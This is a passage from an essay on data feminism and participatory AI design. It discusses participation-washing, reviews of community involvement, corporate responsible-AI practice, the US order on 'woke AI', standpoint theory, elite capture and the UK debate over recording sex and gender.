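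People deciding whether to refuse a data system need to know what would happen without it. Landlords who lose a tenant score may fall back on prejudice, and a police force that gives up one product may buy a similar one. A refusal with an end date can help. The five-year limit in the SafeRent settlement, for example, is long enough to find out whether landlords treat voucher-holders better without a score.

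## Does participation shift power, and have institutions changed?

Organisations that face calls to scrap or repair a data system often offer to consult the people it affects. Critics call this participation-washing when the consultation is for show and gives those people no say over the outcome. The only way to tell is to find out which decisions the participants could change.

### From consultation to ownership

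In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American expert on urban policy, described citizen participation as a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) adapted the idea to AI in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. On their scale, organisers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing a fixed set of options, or collaborate with them on a design. At the far end, participants own the project, so they also decide what it is for and how to run it.

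*The Right to AI* (2025) lists nine participatory projects, including two that belong in the lower half of the scale. The PRISM dataset draws on a survey of 1,500 people about how chatbots should answer, which found cultural disagreements. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the rules they favoured. Participants could write their own rules, which a survey rarely allows, but Anthropic set the question and decided what to do with the model.

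| Mode | Example | What participants decided | What others decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | PRISM | Only their own answers | How to use the answers |
| Include | Collective Constitutional AI | Which rules to propose and support | The question, and the use of the model |
| Collaborate | Feminicide annotation workshops | The labels, together with researchers | Budget and pay |
| Own | Te Hiku Media's speech technology | Purpose, data and licence | Government funding |

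It is less clear whether a standing panel shifts power. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable (EARR)* (2023) describes one that a large technology company set up with experts from policy groups, research organisations and non-profits. The founders wanted to turn the panel's advice into guidance for product teams, and did not want the company to define what member organisations should gain from taking part. Unlike participants in a single workshop, a standing panel can ask what happened to its advice, but the company can still ignore the panel.

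### How much participants usually decide

Delgado and colleagues applied their scale to 80 papers about projects that had involved people in designing an AI system. Every project let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing its features or the threshold for a decision, and only eight sought their help with the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Most projects asked people for their views just once.

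None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly due to the choice of papers, since a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have led to a paper about designing an AI system. The other counts are harder to attribute to the choice of papers.

Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the researchers, who blamed short deadlines, small budgets and targets set by management. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Two hours of participation may well improve the design, but they can leave participants worse off if the organisation later cites them as proof of community support.

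A more recent review, Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), is much more encouraging. It catalogued 131 projects and classed 39 as community-led. Participants helped define the problem in 85 of the 131 (65%), whereas only 10% of Delgado's projects involved people in setting the purpose. The difference comes largely from how each review chose its projects. Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work and left out projects with no documented way for participants to influence decisions. The catalogue therefore shows that community-led AI exists in many places, but not how common it is.

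Even in Mushkani's collection, participants helped with model training in only 16 projects and with model development in nine. People can direct a project without writing code, but some technical choices are also moral ones, such as the decision to make the American health algorithm predict costs instead of illness. A patients' panel that discussed only the programme's aims might never have heard about that decision.

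Companies fall further short of using participation to shift power. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) read guidance from 29 organisations outside the private sector, including governments and international bodies. Of these, 26 recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision-making power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI. The most common reason for involving outsiders was to understand what they needed (58%), and only 11% wanted to give affected people more control. While 28% said their system affected the general public, 4% had involved the public in making it.

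Most of the survey's respondents came from a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, so they may not represent the industry. But longer interviews with ten of them produced similar findings. None of the ten had worked out a system's purpose with the people who would use it or be affected by it. One had reported serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that managers cared mainly about bad publicity.

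### Fourteen partnerships for "social good"

Charities and public agencies might seem better placed than individual users to bargain with AI developers. *Come to us first* examined this through interviews in 2023 with 16 people who had worked for organisations including non-profits, government agencies and international bodies on 14 AI projects. The projects covered subjects from child malnutrition to bees. The researchers did not interview the farmers, refugees and others whom the projects were supposed to help.

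Funders strongly influenced the projects' aims. One organisation offered a technology company several ideas, and the company picked one that was not the organisation's priority. The company's grant paid for a student team to work for three months, and the team published a paper about a model that nobody put into use. Another organisation took about a thousand measurements of grass to train a model of grassland quality, but technical support ended after a year and left it without a working product.

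Funders also affected how much control organisations asked for. A participant from a group working on an Indigenous language wondered whether to let a university lead their joint application, because universities usually won the funding. A partnership can therefore look voluntary and equal even though one side gave up the lead before negotiations began.

Only two of the 14 projects reached real users: a chatbot that answers farmers' questions and a platform for detecting misinformation during elections. The others produced papers, presentations, useful publicity and sometimes a better understanding of the problem. Many participants lowered their expectations over time and came to see these results as valuable. Some projects had not finished, and many ordinary software projects also fail, so the study cannot show that unequal power caused so few projects to reach users.

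The farmers' organisation had insisted that its university partner train the staff, which allowed it to keep the chatbot running after the university left. Participants generally wanted AI teams to approach them before choosing a problem or a tool. The results loosely fit this advice. Community organisations had started seven of the 14 projects, including both successes, but the other five failed to reach users.

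### Why participation may not fix the design

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane, Emanuel Moss and two colleagues warn against expecting too much from participation. They point out that machine learning already depends on mass participation. People who prove they are human by picking out traffic lights are labelling images, usually without pay and often without knowing it. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work". They distinguish it from "participation as consultation", which is brief, and "participation as justice", in which designers and communities form long partnerships that benefit both. They count data feminism among the approaches that aim at justice.

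Their main argument is that consulting people is harder to scale than software. Software is profitable partly because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, but people in each place have different problems and need a separate conversation. If a tenant-screening company spent $20,000 on workshops in one city and then entered 99 others, repeating the workshops would cost almost $2 million, while relying on the first city's answers would cost nothing. The company could truthfully say that tenants had helped to design its product, even though tenants in 99 of its 100 cities had no part in it.

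The history of participatory design gives this argument some support. In the 1970s, Scandinavian workers helped design the technology they would use at work. Large American companies then adopted the method to make better office products, according to *Power to the People?* (2022). Customers benefited, but the people who took part rarely gained power. Sloane and colleagues similarly doubt that a company under pressure to grow can practise participation as justice.

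Some projects did change course because of the people involved. The organisation behind the election platform helped choose a simple linear regression, because a more advanced AI tool would have needed highly trained analysts. The feminicide activists stopped researchers from automating their records. In Pittsburgh, Min Kyung Lee and her colleagues worked with a charity that delivers surplus food. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations each trained a model of how they thought the charity should share out donations, and the system counted each model's choice as a vote on where a delivery should go. Lee's team reported in 2019 that this made the distribution fairer.

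These cases show that participation can change a design in important ways, but they do not refute Sloane and colleagues, whose argument concerns products that spread far from the people consulted. The participants also had something the developers needed. The election organisation had hired the software company and could insist on a tool that suited its needs. The activists were the only people who would use the feminicide alerts. Mary Louis, by contrast, was neither SafeRent's customer nor its user, so a workshop would have let her speak to the company without giving her any leverage over it.

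One risk of the Pittsburgh method is that it still uses a model of someone's views to vote after that person has changed their mind. Delgado and colleagues call such stand-ins "proxies" and question how far they can represent people. Asking participants to retrain their models every year would help.

A practical way to detect participation-washing is to record what participants asked for and what changed as a result. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger of this kind for contributions such as workshop arguments, labels and reports of harm. The ledger would also show when an expert, rather than a member, spoke for an affected group. A company could still reject every request, but would find it harder to claim that participants had shaped the system.

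### Wording, money and decisions

Governments, international bodies and companies have all adopted some of the language of feminist data ethics, but a policy's wording is easy to change. Looking at what an institution spends and who can block its decisions helps show whether anything else has changed.

Most of the change at the United Nations has been in wording. In October 2022 UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, held an expert meeting on technology to prepare for the next session of the Commission on the Status of Women. The experts wrote papers giving their own views rather than official policy, so the papers show only whom UN Women was willing to hear. In March 2023, the commission's member states agreed on conclusions that called for women's full participation and leadership in designing digital technology. The conclusions do not bind governments and have no budget of their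 own.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it mentions participation in the design of AI systems mainly as something voluntary codes of conduct could promote. Companies can ignore these codes without breaking the law.

Canada has gone further by committing money. Its 2021 budget gave the national statistics agency C$172 million over five years to produce more figures broken down by characteristics such as gender, race and disability. These figures should make it easier to find intersectional inequalities hidden in averages, though the agency still decides what to collect. The same budget set aside C$73.5 million over three years for a First Nations data governance strategy, which aims to build information centres run by First Nations. The First Nations strategy is closer to Monroe-White's idea of emancipatory data science than the funding for the statistics agency is.

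Funding feminist aims does not guarantee feminist results, and governments can quickly drop the feminist label. Canada adopted a feminist foreign aid policy in 2017 and directed most of its aid to projects that aimed at least partly at gender equality. In 2023 its auditor general found that the foreign ministry could not show how roughly C$3.5 billion a year in aid had improved the lives of women and girls. The ministry had kept poor records of what its projects achieved. Sweden introduced the first explicitly feminist foreign policy in 2014, and a new government dropped the name in 2022.

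Technology companies began with statements of principle. Of 36 prominent sets of AI principles from companies, governments and other bodies, two appeared in 2014 and 16 in 2018, according to a study cited in Green's (2021) introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action*. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and others also set up ethics teams or advisory boards. Some of this was probably ethics-washing, but later research suggests that working practices changed too.

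*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Before about 2022, individual enthusiasts did most of the work on fairness, and some discovered biases by accident. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs, regular tests and internal databases of failures reported by users. In some companies, good documentation counts towards an employee's performance targets.

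However, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. Users usually take part indirectly, through staff who study their experience, and mostly after the company has settled a product's main features. These companies have changed job titles, procedures and some budgets, but have seldom given outsiders the right to make decisions.

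Five of the review's nine authors work for Microsoft, although its conclusions are unflattering to the industry. A bigger limitation is that most of the studies relied on interviews, and people who agree to discuss responsible AI may work for companies that take it unusually seriously. Only two of the studies used controlled experiments.

### The retreat from responsible AI

The search for these studies ended in August 2025, so the review covers little of what has happened since. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues cite Fabio Tollon and Shannon Vallor's view that institutions first supported responsible AI enthusiastically, then retreated from it to pursue market growth and geopolitical dominance. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, an official US government website, describes a race for "global dominance" in AI.

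Companies began retreating from AI ethics before Trump returned to office. Twitter dismantled its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022. Microsoft cut one of its ethics teams a few months later, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in late 2023. Cost-cutting and competition over generative AI probably explain these decisions better than any government policy. A company can lose its most critical staff and still run its routine tests, so Tollon and Vallor's account is compatible with the progress Deng and colleagues found.

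In the United States, the government then turned against many of the ideas behind this work. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including research on diversity and on misinformation. It ended more than a thousand within weeks, and science education suffered especially badly. In June a federal judge in California ordered the government to restore grants to researchers at the University of California, but projects that have lost their staff may not recover when the money returns.

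On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that sets two conditions for the large language models federal agencies buy. The first is "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into their answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can easily see them.

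The order presents diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the main threat to accuracy. It objects to ideas including unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality, which is central to data feminism. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and a chatbot that said nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

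In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the two conditions. The order remains in effect. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported on 23 October that the US defence department had sent its purchasing officials a memo on how to carry out the order.

Supporters of the order can make a strong case that resembles the feminist critique. A handful of companies influence what millions of people read, and users cannot see the instructions that shape the answers. Someone who objects to unaccountable power over data should object to it even when the people in charge share their politics. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, which users had not asked for, and Google apologised and suspended the feature. A government that buys such a system for its officials is entitled to demand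 accuracy and to know about hidden instructions. The order also leaves companies free to sell whatever they like to everyone else.

This argument justifies the rules on accuracy and disclosure, but not the choice of one set of ideas as the example of bias. The two conditions can also conflict. An accurate summary of the research on the American health algorithm would have to mention unequal access to care, which many scholars would call systemic racism. To look neutral, a cautious company might tell its model to avoid the subject, which would make the answer less accurate.

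A better rule would require the same standard of evidence for claims from any political direction, and would require that the tests for compliance be published. Independent testers could then compare how a model answers similar questions about different groups. Without such tests, the officials who write and enforce the contracts have a good deal of power to decide what counts as neutral.

The order is also a useful comparison for judging feminist policies because its terms can be enforced. Agencies must put its conditions in their contracts, and a company that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay the cost of removing its model. The UN's call for women's participation has no comparable means of enforcement.

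### Do critical approaches lack usable methods?

Another explanation for the limited change is that critics have not told companies what to do. In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) values data feminism and design justice, a related movement for community-led design, but thinks they lack concrete methods that work inside existing institutions.

Lockwood is partly right about skills. Many of the studies in Deng's review found that even staff responsible for this work had too little training. Some staff tried to make a model fair by deleting sex from the data, which had failed at Amazon. Others ran every fairness test in a toolkit and used the ones that suited them. Telling such teams to "examine power" is unlikely to help unless someone also shows them how.

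Usable methods do exist. Practitioners have adapted fairness checklists to their own work, and some say they found risks to customers that they had missed by using a Google guidebook on designing AI for people. Standing panels, paid annotation workshops and the recommendations that Vethman and colleagues collected can also work inside a company. Who holds authority is another obstacle, as the practitioners Vethman's team consulted had expected. In Kallina's survey, developers, senior executives and lawyers usually decided whom to involve. Only 14% of respondents said someone responsible for ethics helped to decide, and 9% named a user experience specialist.

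Lockwood's complaint therefore applies better to improving a product than to sharing control over it. A product team can learn to run a good workshop without its directors giving up any control. But the workshop's participants can have a veto only if the directors agree to it or a law requires it.

German employment law shows that such a veto is practical. Where there is an elected works council, an employer generally needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. One study that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that this tradition had helped German companies establish ethical procedures. Works councils represent employees, so they would not have helped Mary Louis, but a city could give an elected tenants' council similar rights over screening software.

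## Who decides what counts as emancipation?

A tenants' council with a veto over screening software would face several problems. Members might claim to understand the software's harms better than its designers do. The tenants it had hurt most might never come to a meeting, and others might want the landlord to keep screening their neighbours. Philosophers have raised each of these problems for emancipatory approaches in general. Liberals also question whether a public body should act on a disputed theory of justice at all.

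### Does oppression bring better knowledge?

Standpoint theory holds that people in subordinate positions can come to notice what those above them miss. Critics can pose a dilemma. If everyone's knowledge reflects their social position, an oppressed person's does too, and nobody has a neutral basis for ranking it higher. If we rank it by evidence that anyone can check, the person's position seems to add nothing to the justification. The philosopher Cassandra Pinnick has also complained that standpoint theorists offer little empirical support for their claims.

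The dilemma is most damaging to the idea that oppressed people automatically know better. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, notes that standpoint theorists widely reject this idea, which cannot explain why some oppressed people accept the beliefs used to justify their treatment. Tilton finds more support for a related claim, that people in dominant positions can never properly understand an oppression they do not suffer. This claim follows from two premises: only members of an oppressed group can achieve its standpoint, and anyone without that standpoint will miss something important.

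Tilton responds by comparing two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's *Against Our Will* (1975) showed how rape helps men to control women, but it relied on the myth that Black men are especially prone to rape, which Ida B. Wells had challenged with lynching figures 80 years earlier. Gerda Lerner had already criticised the myth in 1972. Being white made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but not inevitable. Tilton adds that the strong claim gives privileged people an excuse. For example, a manager could use the claim that he can never understand racism as a reason not to study his company's figures.

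Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, makes the more modest claim that research should start from marginalised people's lives because those lives raise questions that others are unlikely to ask. They provide "the scientific problems and the research agendas", Harding writes, but not the solutions. In an example she takes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, many men can spend the day on abstract work because women cook, clean and look after children, and the men easily mistake this labour for part of nature. A researcher, male or female, who starts from a woman's day will ask why the work falls to her. The answer may lie in employers' policies or tax law, which her own experience cannot reveal.

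This version escapes the dilemma because social position helps explain who asks a question, but the answer depends on shared evidence. Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, makes a similar distinction. Someone with a physical disability is likely to have better evidence than an able-bodied designer about what makes a city block hard to use. Understanding how power shapes such designs is a further achievement. Toole compares the process of reaching it to professional training and thinks people outside the group can go through it too.

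Most of the proposals about data need only the modest thesis. The feminicide activists noticed which victims the alerts were missing, and anyone could then check whether they were right. Birhane's claim about the people who suffer most from a system needs a stronger thesis and fails for some harms, as she partly concedes. For example, patients' experience alone could not have revealed the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the health algorithm.

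Monroe-White's rule that communities should make the decisions about their data can be justified without a theory of knowledge. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows more medicine, because it is the patient's body. Communities can similarly claim authority over their data because they live with the consequences. Objections to standpoint theory do not affect this argument, but the analogy is imperfect because a community consists of more than one person.

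### Who gets into the room?

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò recalls that a freelance journalist called Helen offered him her notes for an article she had abandoned because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he was also a philosophy professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. His parents had entered the United States under immigration rules that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him into selective classes and then university. These advantages made his life unlike the lives of the people Helen was imagining, and they also led her to offer him the story.

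Táíwò argues that borders, schools and employers determine who gets into a meeting long before it begins. The people who get in are often not typical of the group that others ask them to represent. If everyone else in the room defers to them, the group's most advantaged members gain control of its agenda and resources, even if nobody acts in bad faith. He calls this elite capture.

The effect can be large. Suppose a city has 1,000 Black tenants, 900 without a degree and 100 with one. Half of the non-graduates and one in ten of the graduates have lost an apartment because of a screening score, a total of 460 people, or 46%. The city then sets up an unpaid panel that meets on weekday afternoons, and 18 non-graduates and 30 graduates join. Although every panellist is Black, on average only 12 of the 48, or 25%, will have lost an apartment this way, about half the rate among the tenants they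 represent.

A demand that decisions be made "by and for" a community is open to this objection whenever organisers assume that involving any members of the group satisfies "by". Delgado and colleagues found that organisers usually also choose which members take part. In tenant screening, for example, a panel of graduates might ask for a better explanation of each score, which they could use to appeal, while most rejected tenants would rather have a limit on deposits.

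Táíwò concedes that deferring to the marginalised people in the room is often better than what came before. Defenders of deference can add that a good representative need not be typical. Du Bois had a doctorate from Harvard, and he still used his charts to make a case for families who had never been to a university. But this shows only that well-placed members can serve their group. It doesn't give the group a way to check whether they do, or to replace them if they don't.

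Táíwò would rather build institutions that answer to people who are absent when decisions are made. His example is Flint, Michigan, which began taking its water from the Flint River in April 2014. Within a month, residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled bad. State officials insisted that it was safe and later produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was Black, like many of the residents, but this did not protect them. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the official report wrong. After years of campaigning, the state agreed to a settlement of about $600 million.

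The case also fits Harding's modest thesis. Residents could tell that something was wrong with the water, but lead has no colour, taste or smell, so they needed a laboratory to detect it.

A tenants' council could apply Táíwò's argument by drawing some members at random from rejected applicants, paying them for their time and letting other tenants vote them out. A lottery may not produce skilled negotiators, so the council would probably want some elected members too. These measures would make the council more representative, but they would not make tenants agree about the screening software, which some may like. Flint's residents, by contrast, all wanted water without lead.

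### When people want the system that critics oppose

D'Ignazio and Klein think the police patrol software PredPol should not exist. Yet when Gallup polled Americans in the summer of 2020, weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, 61% of Black respondents wanted the police to spend as much time in their area as they already did, and another 20% wanted more. Wanting patrols is not the same as supporting PredPol, but if most residents want patrols, an outsider who opposes patrols for the residents' own good looks paternalistic.

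A common answer is that people adapt their preferences to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The fox's opinion is a poor guide to his welfare, because it would probably change if someone lowered the branch. The economist Amartya Sen found a real example in a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen thought the widows, who were among the most deprived people in India, reported less illness because they had learned to expect less.

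Martha Nussbaum concluded that governments should secure certain basic capabilities for everyone, such as bodily health and some control over one's surroundings, rather than just satisfy people's existing preferences. In data ethics, this means that a survey showing satisfied users does not prove that a system treats them well.

Critics can use this argument to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them. Uma Narayan objected in 2002 that Western writers tend to see women in other cultures either as dupes who fully accept patriarchal norms or as prisoners who have no choice. She discussed a community of Muslim women in Delhi who found veiling uncomfortable and restrictive but also valued the respect and standing it brought them. They understood the drawbacks and were making the best bargain available.

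Serene Khader offered a stricter test in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). A preference is suspect only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and if the person would probably give it up after reflecting on it and experiencing better conditions. Even then, Khader wanted outsiders to discuss the preference with the people who hold it before trying to change anything.

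Gallup's respondents mostly pass this test, since wanting protection from crime is compatible with flourishing. But Gallup asked only whether the police should spend more, less or the same amount of time nearby. Fewer than one in five Black respondents felt very confident that local officers would treat them with courtesy and respect. Many apparently wanted the patrols but disliked how officers behaved on them. A better survey would describe several ways to make an area safer, with their costs, and let people choose. The researchers should settle the list in advance, so that critics cannot keep adding options until residents give the answer the critics want.

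Narayan's point also applies to the Tattle contributors who would let social media companies have the slur list for free. They doubted they could get anything better, and the best response to such a realistic judgement is to improve their choices. If people still want the system once they have better choices, anyone who connects ethics with people's power over their own lives, as Waelen does, has a strong reason to accept their decision.

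This has a limit, because some decisions mainly affect people other than those who favour them. A majority may want more police patrols, while a small number of young men are subjected to most of the stops. The young men's objection would be no weaker if their neighbours had thought carefully about the matter.

### Should public bodies take sides?

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that reasonable people in a free society will always disagree about religion, morality and the good life. He concluded that because the state can force them all to obey, it should justify its most basic uses of power with reasons they could all reasonably accept. On this view, a feminist collective may act on Collins's matrix of domination because people who reject the theory can stay away, but a census office has less freedom to do so because it can compel those people to take part. In England,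 a household that refuses to complete the census risks a fine of up to £1,000.

The objection applies to professionals too. A city's data scientist who raises one group's scores because of a theory most voters do not accept has made a political decision that nobody elected her to make. To be consistent, she would also have to let a colleague act on a theory she finds repugnant. The American order against "woke AI" shows how quickly a new government can use the same power for opposite ends.

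The best-known reply is that neutrality also favors one side. Harding explains how this can happen even when researchers follow the rules. If several teams repeat a study, differences in their values will tend to produce differences in their results. But an assumption that all the teams share affects every result in the same way, so repeating the study cannot reveal it.

Gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of an economy, contains an assumption of this kind. It leaves out unpaid cooking, cleaning and childcare, and statisticians around the world can get consistent figures by following the same rules without questioning the omission. Feminists argued for decades that someone should count this work. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has since estimated that unpaid household work was worth £1.24 trillion in 2016, or about 63% of GDP.

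Liberals can accept all of this, because they usually ask for neutral reasons, not neutral effects, since almost any policy suits some people better than others. A government can justify publishing figures on unpaid work on the grounds that planners need to predict demand for childcare, and someone who thinks mothers should stay at home can accept that reason. Much of data feminism passes the same test, including checking who is missing from a dataset and letting people appeal. A higher risk threshold for Black defendants is much harder to justify this way.

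Another weakness of Rawls's position is that people disagree about justice as well as about the good life, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has stressed. Any list of reasons that everyone could accept will therefore be controversial, so liberals cannot claim to be neutral. This disagreement is a better reason for officials to publish the assumptions behind their figures, and to leave disputed choices to elected bodies that must respect basic rights, than for officials to settle the dispute themselves, which it does not entitle them to do.

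### Sex, gender identity or both?

Feminists in Britain disagree about the question on sex or gender that appears on almost every official form. In February 2024 the Conservative government commissioned the sociologist Alice Sullivan to review how public bodies record sex and gender identity. Sullivan (2025), in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and policies and found a "widespread loss of data on sex". Her count of surveys in a national archive suggests that most of the change happened within a decade. The table groups questions by what they asked, whether they were labelled "sex" or "gender".

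| Date of survey | Asked about sex | Asked about gender identity |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2009 | 73 | 0 |
| 2010–2014 | 66 | 2 |
| 2015–2019 | 47 | 22 |
| 2020 onward | 23 | 47 |

Sullivan wants public bodies to ask "What is your sex?", with the answers "female" and "male" and a note that the question means sex at birth. Those that also need to know about gender identity would ask separately whether someone is trans. She argues that combining the two in one question makes it impossible to separate their effects. Anthony Finkelstein, who heads City St George's, University of London, agreed that research without sex as a basic variable would be "weaker and less reliable", according to Times Higher Education's *City v-c backs Sullivan Review on gender question in research* (2026).

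Mixing sex and gender identity in records matters most when one group is much smaller than the other. Suppose courts convict 980 males and 20 females of an offence, and the records list ten of the males as women. The male figure falls by about 1%, but the female figure rises by 50%.

Poor questions also distort figures about trans people. The 2021 census of England and Wales asked whether people's gender identity was the same as their sex registered at birth, and 262,000 people answered no. The sociologist Michael Biggs found that people who spoke little English were unusually likely to answer no, which suggests that many had misunderstood the question. If 300 people in every 100,000 are trans and one in 500 of the others misreads the question, about 40% of those who appear to be trans are not. The statistics regulator later withdrew the results' accreditation.

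Sullivan's critics think her remedy would do harm. The University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026) describes the first peer-reviewed response, by Jay Todd and Felicity Callard. They argue that sex and gender are both partly social, that some intersex people would struggle to choose between two answers, and that researchers should respect how participants describe themselves. They also object to letting interviewers record sex by observation, which could misclassify both trans and non-trans people.

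The new questions might also produce worse data. The campaign group TransActual told Personnel Today that the questions would make figures on sex and gender "far less reliable". Trans Safety Network (2025), another campaign group, plausibly argues that people who fear mistreatment may refuse to answer or avoid the service altogether, because a truthful answer about sex at birth can reveal that they are trans. It also cites research on four common blood tests, which found that laboratories should judge the results of patients on long-term hormone treatment by the normal range for their gender identity. A record of sex at birth alone could therefore mislead a doctor, and a changed record could cause a patient to miss an invitation to cancer screening.

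Both sides also accuse each other of speaking for too few people. Sullivan warns that campaign groups may not reflect the majority opinion of those they claim to represent, a concern Táíwò would recognise. PinkNews' *Government asked to reject ‘biased’ review by academic with ties to gender-critical* (2025) reported that two LGBTQ+ organisations called her review biased because she advises a gender-critical group. Such groups think gender identity should not replace biological sex in law and policy. Trans Safety Network says trans people had no opportunity to contribute. This is overstated, since the review took public submissions for eight weeks and interviewed LGBT advocacy groups. But Todd and Callard found no evidence that trans people helped to design or write it, so at most they were consulted.

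Data feminism offers arguments to both sides. D'Ignazio and Klein want analysts to challenge the gender binary, and their paradox of exposure explains why some trans people would rather not answer. But they also repeatedly make the same complaint as Sullivan, that a disadvantaged group is disappearing from official figures. Gloria Champine could show that NASA promoted women more slowly only because its records identified which employees were women. Examining power does not settle the dispute either, since Sullivan points to activist staff networks inside public bodies and her critics point out that a government commissioned her review.

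The principle of considering context is more useful, because many of these conflicts disappear once an organisation says what it needs to know. A cervical screening service needs to know who has a cervix. Researchers studying discrimination at work may need to know both an applicant's sex and how employers perceive the applicant. Someone writing a letter needs only a name and title.

Experts have also come to agree on part of the answer. In 2022 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended asking separately about sex at birth and current gender where possible. They differed from Sullivan mainly in preferring gender as the default for most purposes, where she prefers sex. Statisticians could investigate the dispute about reliability by giving random samples different versions of a form and comparing how many people refuse to answer or misunderstand.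 They would have to include enough trans people to measure their reactions as well as everyone else's.

No experiment can settle cases in which an institution has to act on a single category, such as when it decides who may use a women's refuge. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, according to the House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act*. The ruling did not settle what the Act ought to say. Women who want a refuge that excludes anyone born male can describe a real disadvantage, and so can trans women who need a refuge from violence. Data feminists can insist that officials hear both groups and collect evidence about the risks to each, but data feminism has no rule for deciding between them when their interests still conflict. An elected legislature would have to make that choice.
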